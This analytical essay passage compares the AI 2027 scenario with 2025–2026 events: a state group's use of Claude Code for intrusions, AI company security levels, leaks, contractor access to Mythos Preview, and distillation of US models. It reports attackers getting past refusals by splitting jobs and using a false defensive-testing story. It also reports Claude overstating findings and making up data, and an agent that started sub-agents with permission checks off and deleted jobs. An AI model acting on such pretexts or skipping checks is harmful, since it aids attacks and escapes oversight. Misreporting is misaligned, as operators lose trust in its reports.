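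The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. If that means three to five, the attackers got into between a tenth and a sixth of their targets, though Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude and may have missed some. Press reports both overstated and understated the attackers' success. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by reporting that at least 30 organisations had been breached, while heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* said Anthropic had reported that the attack was ultimately prevented.

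The attackers began by building a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, that broke an intrusion into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Claude did the jobs with standard security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers added a cover story about defensive testing for a real cybersecurity firm. According to Anthropic's full report, they claimed to work for the firm, but according to its summary, they told Claude that it worked there.

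| Stage | Claude Code's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very little | Built the framework, chose the targets, supplied the cover story |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the move to a real attack |
| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what they opened | Reviewed the passwords, authorised access to sensitive systems |
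| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take and keep |
| Records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Claude could keep working on a target over several days without anyone reminding it where it had stopped. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another example, Claude spent two to six hours getting into a database, copying its contents and sorting them, and the person spent five to twenty minutes.

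Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. Anthropic wrote in its full report that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Claude reported some passwords that did not work and some important discoveries that turned out to be public information. The summary, however, mentions only occasional errors. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gave no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their time the operators spent checking.

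As the last row of the table suggests, Anthropic may not have ended every intrusion by closing the accounts. If GTG-1002 had already handed its access to other teams, those teams could have stayed inside a victim's network without Claude until the victim found them.

### What the 80 to 90% counts

The best-known number from the case is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but three accounts describe that work differently. The full report gives the number as the AI's share of "all tactical work", with people in charge of strategy, while the summary gives it as a share of the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress on 17 December. He estimated that the group had automated 80 to 90% of the work that previously required humans, according to the transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum,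 AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

Anthropic based its estimate on the operation's pace, request volume and activity patterns, but did not publish the calculation. Its two timed examples allow a rough check. Claude accounts for 95 to 97% of the working time if its shortest times are paired with the operator's shortest and its longest with the operator's longest. Pairing Claude's shortest times with the operator's longest gives the lowest share, 86%.

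Claude's share of the work looks very different when counted in other ways. It made thousands of requests at the peak of the operation, so it probably performed more than 99% of the actions, but its share of the decisions was close to zero. Anthropic estimated that each campaign had four to six critical decision points, and people made the decision at each one. The operators started a campaign by entering a target, so 30 targets would mean at most about 180 such decisions, and probably far fewer, because most of the attacks did not get far enough to need them all.

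Graham's version, the labour saved, is the easiest to compare with evidence outside the logs. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the job would have taken about ten people. Replacing ten people with one operator saves 90% of the labour, and replacing them with two saves 80%, which matches the published range. Anthropic did not disclose the number of operators, so this may be a coincidence. Ten experienced people is also the team size in RAND's third class of attacker, which includes criminal syndicates. If Klein is right, a very small crew using Claude did a job that RAND associates with a syndicate.

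That comparison leaves out the work people did to build the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system to build. The attackers also had to connect Claude to its tools and keep the servers running. An attacker who builds all this for one target may save no labour, but can reuse it on the next target with little extra work. The AI's share of the total effort therefore grows with every target.

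The newer element in Anthropic's account is that, between running tools, Claude interpreted a scan, picked a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and judged which of the stolen data mattered, all of which hackers used to do themselves. Automating a high share of the actions is not new in itself, since an ordinary network scanner sends thousands of probes after one command. Speed proves little either. Anthropic's summary first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and the next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. People cannot type that fast, but simple scripts can send requests at that rate.

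### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers began criticising the report within a day. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, which other organisations could use to check whether the same attackers had broken into their systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. For anyone who wanted to act on it, he wrote, "there's nothing in the report". Heise reported that Daniel Card, another researcher, called it a "marketing stunt".

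Anthropic agreed with Beaumont that the tools were familiar, and its report describes an operation that relied overwhelmingly on open-source software. Beaumont concluded that the threat was familiar too, while Anthropic concluded that less skilled groups could soon run attacks like this, because the attackers had needed to develop so little themselves. The low success rate is some evidence for Beaumont's view, since the attackers apparently failed to breach most of their targets. But an attacker who can try 30 organisations with a few people's labour can tolerate a low success rate.

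Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This would help those organisations defend themselves, but not a chemical company without an agreement, and it leaves the public with no way to test Anthropic's account.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted more detail. She wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how reliable its output had been. The four to six decision points partly answer another of her questions, how often people had to step in. Her question about standard tools is still the important one, and answering it would take a comparison that Anthropic did not publish, such as one with the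 time the same operators needed without Claude.

The accusation that the report was marketing is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic was reporting on its own product and used the report to recommend AI for cyber defence, noting that its investigators had relied heavily on Claude. But the company also had something to lose by admitting that a foreign state had got around its safeguards. The most inflated claims are in the headlines and opening paragraphs, where Anthropic described a large attack "without substantial human intervention". The details further down support a smaller claim, which Klein made himself when he told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

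Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, doubted the story for a different reason. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build a private one, and suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. But according to Google's report, APT41 and at least one other group linked to China used Gemini, which Google also watches, in 2025, and nothing suggests they wanted publicity. Groups like these may have preferred a better model and accepted the risk of losing an account.

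As evidence of a link to China, Klein cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and a list of targets that fitted the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence, because they are easy to fake and a private contractor would keep them too. The overlaps are stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published them. Klein said there was other evidence he could not share. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times report cited in *Security Researchers Question Whether Coding Agents Allow Unprecedented Automated Attacks*.

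Later publications repeated the attribution without adding evidence. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, attributes the campaign to a group with a "likely China nexus". This is more cautious than Anthropic's wording, but the entry cites Anthropic for the details. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) goes further, saying the case "settled a question that had been theoretical until then", and also relies only on Anthropic's account. The public case against China therefore comes from one company. Anthropic could see the attackers' requests, which are good evidence of what they did with Claude but weaker evidence of who they were.

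Politicians also described the AI's role inconsistently. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". At the hearing three weeks later, the subcommittee chairman Josh Brecheen said it showed that complex attacks could now run "with little to no human interaction". Anthropic's description of the human approval points supports the November wording.

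### A route the scenario left out

In *AI 2027*, China steals the Agent-2 model in February 2027, seventeen months after Anthropic caught GTG-1002. That group needed only accounts to use Claude in its campaign. Graham told the committee that nobody had compromised Claude's code or infiltrated Anthropic, so the campaign would not have changed the company's grade on RAND's security scale.

An account with an AI company is less useful to a state hacking group than a stolen copy of the model's weights, because the company can monitor the account and close it. Anthropic eventually noticed GTG-1002's misuse because it went on for so long, and then cut the group off. Accounts are much easier to get than weights, though, and GTG-1002 broke into several organisations before it lost its accounts.

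Up to October 2027, when the story splits into two endings, *AI 2027* never shows a state using a public OpenBrain model to hack other organisations. Neither does Dean's security supplement. *AI 2027* does include conditions that could make such attacks possible. Agent-1 is good at hacking, OpenBrain sells it to the public in early 2026, and a footnote in the PDF edition says that in 2025 people will still be able to get AIs to say all sorts of things if they try.

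The story returns to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its refusals, as a terrorism risk. In July 2027, outside testers find that Agent-3-mini could help amateurs make biological weapons, but it resists jailbreaks so well that terrorists can do little with it while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. A month later, OpenBrain assures the President that it has eliminated jailbreaks. These predictions can't be checked yet because they are for July and August 2027.

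In AI 2027, OpenBrain gives the government a similar assurance in late 2025, that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests. But AI 2027 says only that training will "hopefully" make the model harmless, and that the company has no way to check whether it worked. In the real late 2025, Anthropic told Congress how a state had got past its model's refusals. The refusals had forced the attackers to disguise their work, but it was account monitoring that ended the campaign's use of Claude.

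Outsiders cannot observe whether an AI company privately gave officials an assurance like OpenBrain's. The theft of Agent-2 is not yet due. None of the six labels fits state hacking through a public model, because AI 2027 made no forecast about it. GTG-1002 exposed this omission less than six months after publication. The case does support Alexander's more general expectation, set out when the scenario appeared, that hacking would be one of the first AI abilities to matter between states.

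The omission also affects how to read Dean's numbers. He gave each country the hacking ability of its own leading company, and had OpenBrain well ahead of DeepCent in December 2025. But Chinese hackers can use Claude and any other model American companies sell, for as long as they keep their accounts. An American lead of the size Dean forecast would therefore protect the US only where its companies keep their best models to themselves.

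## 2025 and 2026: leaks, insiders and break-ins at AI companies

GTG-1002 used Claude to attack other organisations, not Anthropic itself. *AI 2027* also puts the leading American AI company's own defences at SL2 in early 2026 and at SL3 by the middle of the year. Nobody officially grades AI companies on RAND's scale, so the available evidence is what the companies say they can withstand and the cases in which somebody obtained something from them.

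### What the companies say they can withstand

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it released its model Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), described in its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales. Anthropic's levels depend on how dangerous a model is, and it chose ASL-3 because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons. The protections include security because a thief with the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters and monitoring.

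The ASL-3 standard aims to protect the weights against most attackers, including activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not aim to protect them against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or against about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Its protection against outsiders is close to RAND's SL3.

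ASL-3 falls short against insiders. RAND puts a disgruntled employee in the same class as a syndicate, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain's work towards SL3 includes protection from insiders. ASL-3 covers only "basic" insiders, meaning people with no access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has that access, or can request it for a limited time, is a "sophisticated" insider and out of scope. These labels depend on access, not skill, so even a new researcher who may request an hour with the weights counts as sophisticated.

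Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before Opus 4 came out, according to the version history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote, but the company no longer promises that the standard will protect the weights from the people best placed to steal them. But any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop a sophisticated insider.

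The definition may also apply to people outside Anthropic, because Claude runs in the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Read literally, it would exclude any of their employees who can access the machines that process the weights. Anthropic does require these partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders.

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. The one most relevant to the forecast limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Dean considered this the main challenge of reaching SL3 and did not expect companies to have much reason to attempt it before 2026. Anthropic had started by May 2025, but it called the limits preliminary. It hoped to tighten them "over time" until a thief would struggle to finish before being noticed. The scenario's figure for security staff was close to Anthropic's.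 About 5% of OpenBrain's employees work on security in early 2026, and Anthropic counted 5.2% of its staff in security and related jobs in 2025.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave more detail than the company had the year before, listing ten notable controls on the model weights. For example, only approved company devices can log in to the systems that hold the weights, and requests from outside approved networks fail even with a stolen password. Anthropic still did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state attackers, which it said would take investment "beyond what we've currently achieved".

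Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in the same month. The April version separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under earlier versions, the company had committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level.

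Anthropic says it made the change because if one developer stops to improve its safety measures and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Dean argues that a valuable lead gives a company a reason to guard its models, but a lead also gives it a reason not to slow down. In AI 2027, OpenBrain mostly blocks security measures that would delay research.

By August 2026, the same attackers were still out of scope. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, notes that Anthropic said no leading AI developer, itself included, could defend against sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days. The public version of Anthropic's report redacts caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell which of the ten work as described.

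Anthropic also expected protection to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defenders can adapt. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic checks customers more closely and makes it harder to copy a model by training on its answers.

In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) set a deadline of 1 July 2027 for most of a long list of security improvements to protect its models' weights and training from compromise. In May 2026 it was sceptical that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had put little work into the physical security these would need. Anthropic also says in the roadmap that AI could plausibly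 automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", several months before the deadline.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety frameworks with security requirements. Google DeepMind's recommends specific RAND security levels for models that reach certain dangerous abilities, while OpenAI's uses its own standards, called High and Critical. Both describe how well certain models should be protected, but outsiders can't learn from them which attackers the company could stop today, so the most direct public statement about either company's limits comes from a competitor.

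### Employees who took documents

The clearest proven theft of AI know-how happened before AI 2027 was written. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that between 2022 and 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account while preparing to work for, and then start, technology companies in China. The documents covered the chips Google uses to train and run AI models and the software that connects them.

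Ding did not take model weights. His case fits Dean's decision to grade weights and secrets separately. Dean thought that Google might already be at SL3 for its weights, but an employee could still take its engineering documents. Ding stole secrets for about a year without needing a hacking team or a budget. He belongs in RAND's third class only because he was an insider.

The verdict is also one of the few pieces of public evidence on spying inside AI companies that a court has tested. Economic espionage, unlike ordinary theft of trade secrets, requires that the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. The verdict does not confirm Dean's estimate of 10 compromised employees at the leading company in December 2025, since one conviction for acts in 2022 and 2023 can't establish a rate for another company in another year.

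Rivals can also gain secrets by hiring. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential information about its Grok models and accepted a job at OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging a wider effort to obtain secrets by recruiting its staff, which OpenAI denied. A judge dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. These are one company's allegations against a competitor and deserve much less weight than a conviction. They do illustrate a gap in the scenario, whose spies work for China. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it and have the same reasons to want its secrets.

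### Leaks without an attacker

Anthropic accidentally published its own confidential material twice in the spring of 2026. In March, Fortune (2026) revealed Claude Mythos, an unannounced model, after a security lapse exposed details about it. According to eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns*, Fortune found nearly 3,000 exposed files linked to Anthropic's blog. The leaked text described Mythos as the company's most capable model so far and warned of "unprecedented" cyber risks.

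A few days later, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that included a file anyone could use to reconstruct the tool's roughly half a million lines of source code. The company blamed a human error in packaging.

Anyone with a web browser could have read these files, so even RAND's weakest attackers would have succeeded. But neither leak involved model weights, and neither counts as a theft of algorithmic secrets by Dean's definition, which covers only the most useful research findings of the past month. Claude Code's source shows how a product uses a model, and the draft announcement is about what a company plans to sell. The leaks are evidence of careless handling of confidential files, which might or might not extend to the most important ones.

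### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

Anthropic considered Mythos too good at hacking for general release. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a version called Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. A small group of outsiders gained access to the model the same day.

The group communicated in a private Discord channel, where members collected information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web's summary of a Bloomberg report of 21 April, they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. Enterprise Security Tech reports that they allegedly worked out where to look with the help of data from an earlier breach of Mercor, a company that recruits contractors to produce training data for AI developers, and then used a contractor's credentials. An Anthropic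 spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*).

If those accounts are right, the break-in depended on two suppliers. One had lost data showing how Anthropic named and hosted its models, and somebody with legitimate access to the other's systems let the group use that access. Either weakness alone might have been harmless, since a model's address is useless without credentials and a contractor's credentials normally give access only to the models the contractor works on.

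Anthropic's August risk report describes a similar incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model, and used it for models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and included Mythos Preview for roughly two of them. An outsider alerted Anthropic in April, and the company stopped the access within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or broken into its core networks.

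The press and Anthropic are probably describing the same incident. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April and Bloomberg published its story two weeks later, on 21 April. Both accounts involve contractors and a supplier's systems. The main difference is that the press describes a guessed address and Anthropic describes a stolen key, but the group could have needed both. Neither account mentions the other, so there may have been two groups.

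The intruders could use Mythos Preview until Anthropic closed their route in, but they never obtained the weights, which stayed on the company's servers. A thief with the weights could have kept using the model and retrained it to stop refusing requests. Temporary access can still do damage, particularly when a model has been restricted because of its hacking ability. The intruders also faced weaker safeguards than a paying customer would have, because the filters against biological weapons were off on this route.

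From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. Suppliers had vetted them, often without checks that would have stopped even an amateur. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the suppliers.

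In the same month that the gap opened, Anthropic began requiring partners that host its models to have equivalent security. Its data-labelling suppliers were evidently a weaker point. A limit on outgoing data protects a file of several terabytes from theft, but it does nothing against a contractor with a login. A security expert told Fortune that the leak of access "was bound to happen" and that adding more people to the group made it more likely.

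### Who noticed

In the scenario, an AI that monitors network traffic detects the theft of Agent-2 immediately. In the real incidents, Anthropic learned about the contractors from a tip, and Fortune found the draft announcement.

A third failure happened entirely inside Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company noticed because the jobs were gone, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still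 does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had let a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking its system for monitoring AI activity. The researcher found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. These failures concern the monitoring of AI agents and contractors. The limit on data leaving the weight servers is a separate system, and no public case has tested whether it would catch someone stealing the weights.

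### How strong the attackers had to be

The next table gives the weakest of RAND's attacker classes that could have carried out each incident. These are rough estimates based on what each incident required, since most of the attackers have not been publicly identified. The last row is a supply-chain compromise of TanStack, a set of free software components that many web developers use. The compromise reached two OpenAI employees' devices.

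| Case | What the attackers or finders reached | Weakest class needed | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, 2022–23 | Google's documents on AI chips and software | OC3 | An employee with legitimate access |
| xAI's claims, 2025 | Confidential information about Grok, allegedly | OC3 | An employee with legitimate access |
| Draft text on Mythos, March 2026 | Unpublished announcements | OC1 | Files open to the public |
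| Claude Code, March 2026 | A product's source code | OC1 | Anthropic published it by mistake |
| Mercor, March 2026 | A supplier's data | OC2 or OC3 | Harmful code in LiteLLM, a free software component that Mercor used |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model, without the weights | OC1 or OC2 | Hobbyists with a contractor's access |
| TanStack, 2026 | Two OpenAI employees' devices | OC2 or OC3 | Harmful code in a shared component, not aimed only at OpenAI |

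None of the cases needed a state's resources. The estimate for Mythos Preview is the least certain, because RAND places insiders in OC3 and a contractor is a kind of insider. But the contractors worked for a supplier that Anthropic did not control, and tens of thousands of people had similar jobs. A group that can find one willing contractor among them does not need a million-dollar budget.

Cases like these are stronger evidence against a high security level than a successful attack by a strong group would be. Dean's definition of SL3 requires a 95% chance of stopping an OC3 team, so an SL3 company ought to stop weaker attackers even more reliably. If an SL2 company stops an OC2 attacker 95% of the time and an SL3 company stops the same attacker 99% of the time, a successful break-in by that attacker is five times as likely at the SL2 company. Learning of one should therefore multiply the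 odds that a company is SL2 rather than SL3 by five.

A year with no known successful attacks is much weaker evidence of a company's security level. If the same attacker makes ten independent attempts, all ten fail about 60% of the time at the SL2 company and about 90% of the time at the SL3 company. A clean record is therefore only one and a half times as likely at the SL3 company, even if every success becomes public.

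This reasoning applies only when the attackers got what the level protects. Nobody in the table took a leading model's weights, so these cases can't be used to grade weight security. They give only indirect evidence about it, through what they reveal about suppliers, employee devices and monitoring. Ding's theft is direct evidence of how well Google protected algorithmic secrets in 2023. The other cases show no comparable loss of research methods.

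### SL2 in early 2026, SL3 by the summer

AI 2027 was right that Anthropic, a leading company, would still be below SL3 in early 2026, the scenario's first date. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic claims protection against most outside criminals but not against insiders who can reach the weights. That is short of SL3 and consistent with SL2. It is also consistent with Dean's forecast of 2.7 for the weights in December 2025, although no public evidence could distinguish 2.7 from 2.3. The prediction can't be checked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

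AI 2027's prediction that the leading company would reach SL3 by mid-2026 did not hold for Anthropic. SL3 requires a company to withstand sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic's August report, which covers the period up to mid-July, still puts them out of scope. Some doubt remains because Anthropic groups those insiders with the most capable states when it says that nobody can yet stop them. Its security could in principle be good enough against the insiders and fail only against the states, but Anthropic has never claimed this. The forecasters' own doubts about SL3, which concerned current AI agents, also suggest that the prediction failed. Whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind reached SL3 by mid-2026 is likewise not observable.

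Dean's separate forecast that secrets would stay at SL2 throughout 2026 is harder to grade, because it concerns the most valuable few pages of each month's research. A company that lost those pages might not know, and if it did, it would have little reason to announce it. None of the public cases contradicts the forecast, and a company whose suppliers could let hobbyists reach its most restricted model probably doesn't protect a page of notes to SL3.

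## 2025 and 2026: copying US models through their public interfaces

None of the known break-ins at AI companies gave anyone a leading model's weights. But American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of copying the models' abilities by distillation. The developers allegedly queried the models through the interfaces customers use, often with fake accounts, and trained their own models on the answers.

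### How distillation works

A developer that wants to copy a skill, such as programming, writes many tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. After discarding the bad answers, it trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers to the same tasks. The teacher can also grade answers, which produces the scores a model needs for reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude do this using a list of criteria.

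Copiers particularly want the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because a copy trained on it can learn the steps as well as the conclusion, and apply those steps to other problems. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to ask about, while copying through the public interface improves a model the copier already has. The copier also needs chips to train its model and has to collect new answers whenever the original improves. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

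General skills seem to transfer best. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company's own experiments produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, though it gives no figures. A distilled model does not inherit the original model's safeguards, and the company found that it could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either, because better reasoning helps with almost everything.

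### What 10 million exchanges amount to

A copier that collected 10 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, counting question and answer together, would have 20 billion tokens, or about 80 gigabytes of text at 4 bytes per token. The file that China steals in *AI 2027* is about 3 terabytes, or 37 times as large. Dean's figure for the leading model of December 2026, 8 terabytes, is 100 times as large as the collected text.

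If the copier spreads the work over 24,000 accounts and 30 days, each account makes about 14 requests a day, as an ordinary customer might. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, collecting all the data costs $200,000. That is within the budget RAND attributes to a criminal syndicate, although the copier still has to pay for training the student model.

The copier benefits more from how the data leaves the company than from the data's small size. The company sells the model's answers, so it has to send them to customers, and it can only try to work out which customers are collecting them as training data.

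### The accusations up to February 2026

The first accusations became public before AI 2027 came out. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

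In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, including with new, better disguised methods, according to Defense One (2026). On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies went through resellers, which run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot.

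Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and data attached to the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These attributions are more specific than anything Anthropic published about who was behind GTG-1002, though outsiders can't check them either. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

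### The September counts

In its September report, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. The table compares the report's counts with the earlier ones. The daily rates assume that each campaign ran for the whole period given.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
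| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | none | none |
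| SenseTime | not accused | no count | none | none |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, more than 11 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The counts also cover periods too different in length to rank the companies by total: DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate is about half of Alibaba's. The counts overstate how much training data the companies collected, since most of Zhipu's exchanges went into cleaning up answers it already had.

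At 2,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would fill 1.2 terabytes and cost about $3 million. Alibaba made little effort to look like an ordinary customer. At its peak it held nearly 3 million exchanges a day through some 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account. Every request included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning in its answer, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. Another company, which Anthropic did not name, sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

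Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model but received Claude's answers, and Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This gave Moonshot realistic tasks it didn't have to write, but it also sent customers' secrets to an American company. One user, whom Anthropic considered likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person. Anthropic also received working passwords for a Russian government database through DeepSeek.

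SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to American models, and Anthropic thinks it did so to collect the customers' conversations. These methods are especially hard to stop because the customers asking the questions may be genuine. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes the trade in third-party conversations as a harder problem than direct copying.

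### Zhipu and Fable

Anthropic wrote that one distillation case involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. It did not say which case, but the only one it described is Zhipu's. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking ability of Fable, the strongest model Anthropic sells to the general public. Fable's safeguards against hacking spoiled the results, and Zhipu gave up.

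Zhipu's employees then turned to another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. They chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker than Fable's. Fable's protections therefore kept Zhipu away from Fable but did not end the campaign. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in a September 2026 advisory about Chinese companies' distillation of American models that Moonshot had extracted significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic did not mention this, and it described the campaigns it had attributed to Chinese companies as aimed at its Opus models. The agencies may have known of access through a reseller or cloud provider that Anthropic could not connect to Moonshot, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

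The advisory has a clearer problem with its dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The models they listed include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September. DeepSeek may have used these three for later versions of its models, but they can't have contributed to the R1 it released in January 2025.

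The advisory still adds some support, because its list of six companies includes five of the seven Anthropic named. It also covers copying from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September. Several publishers with access to different logs now say that Moonshot and DeepSeek copied US models, which makes the basic claim much stronger than it was in early 2025. Estimates of the campaigns' size still rely mostly on Anthropic's counts.

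### Common practice, breach of terms or espionage

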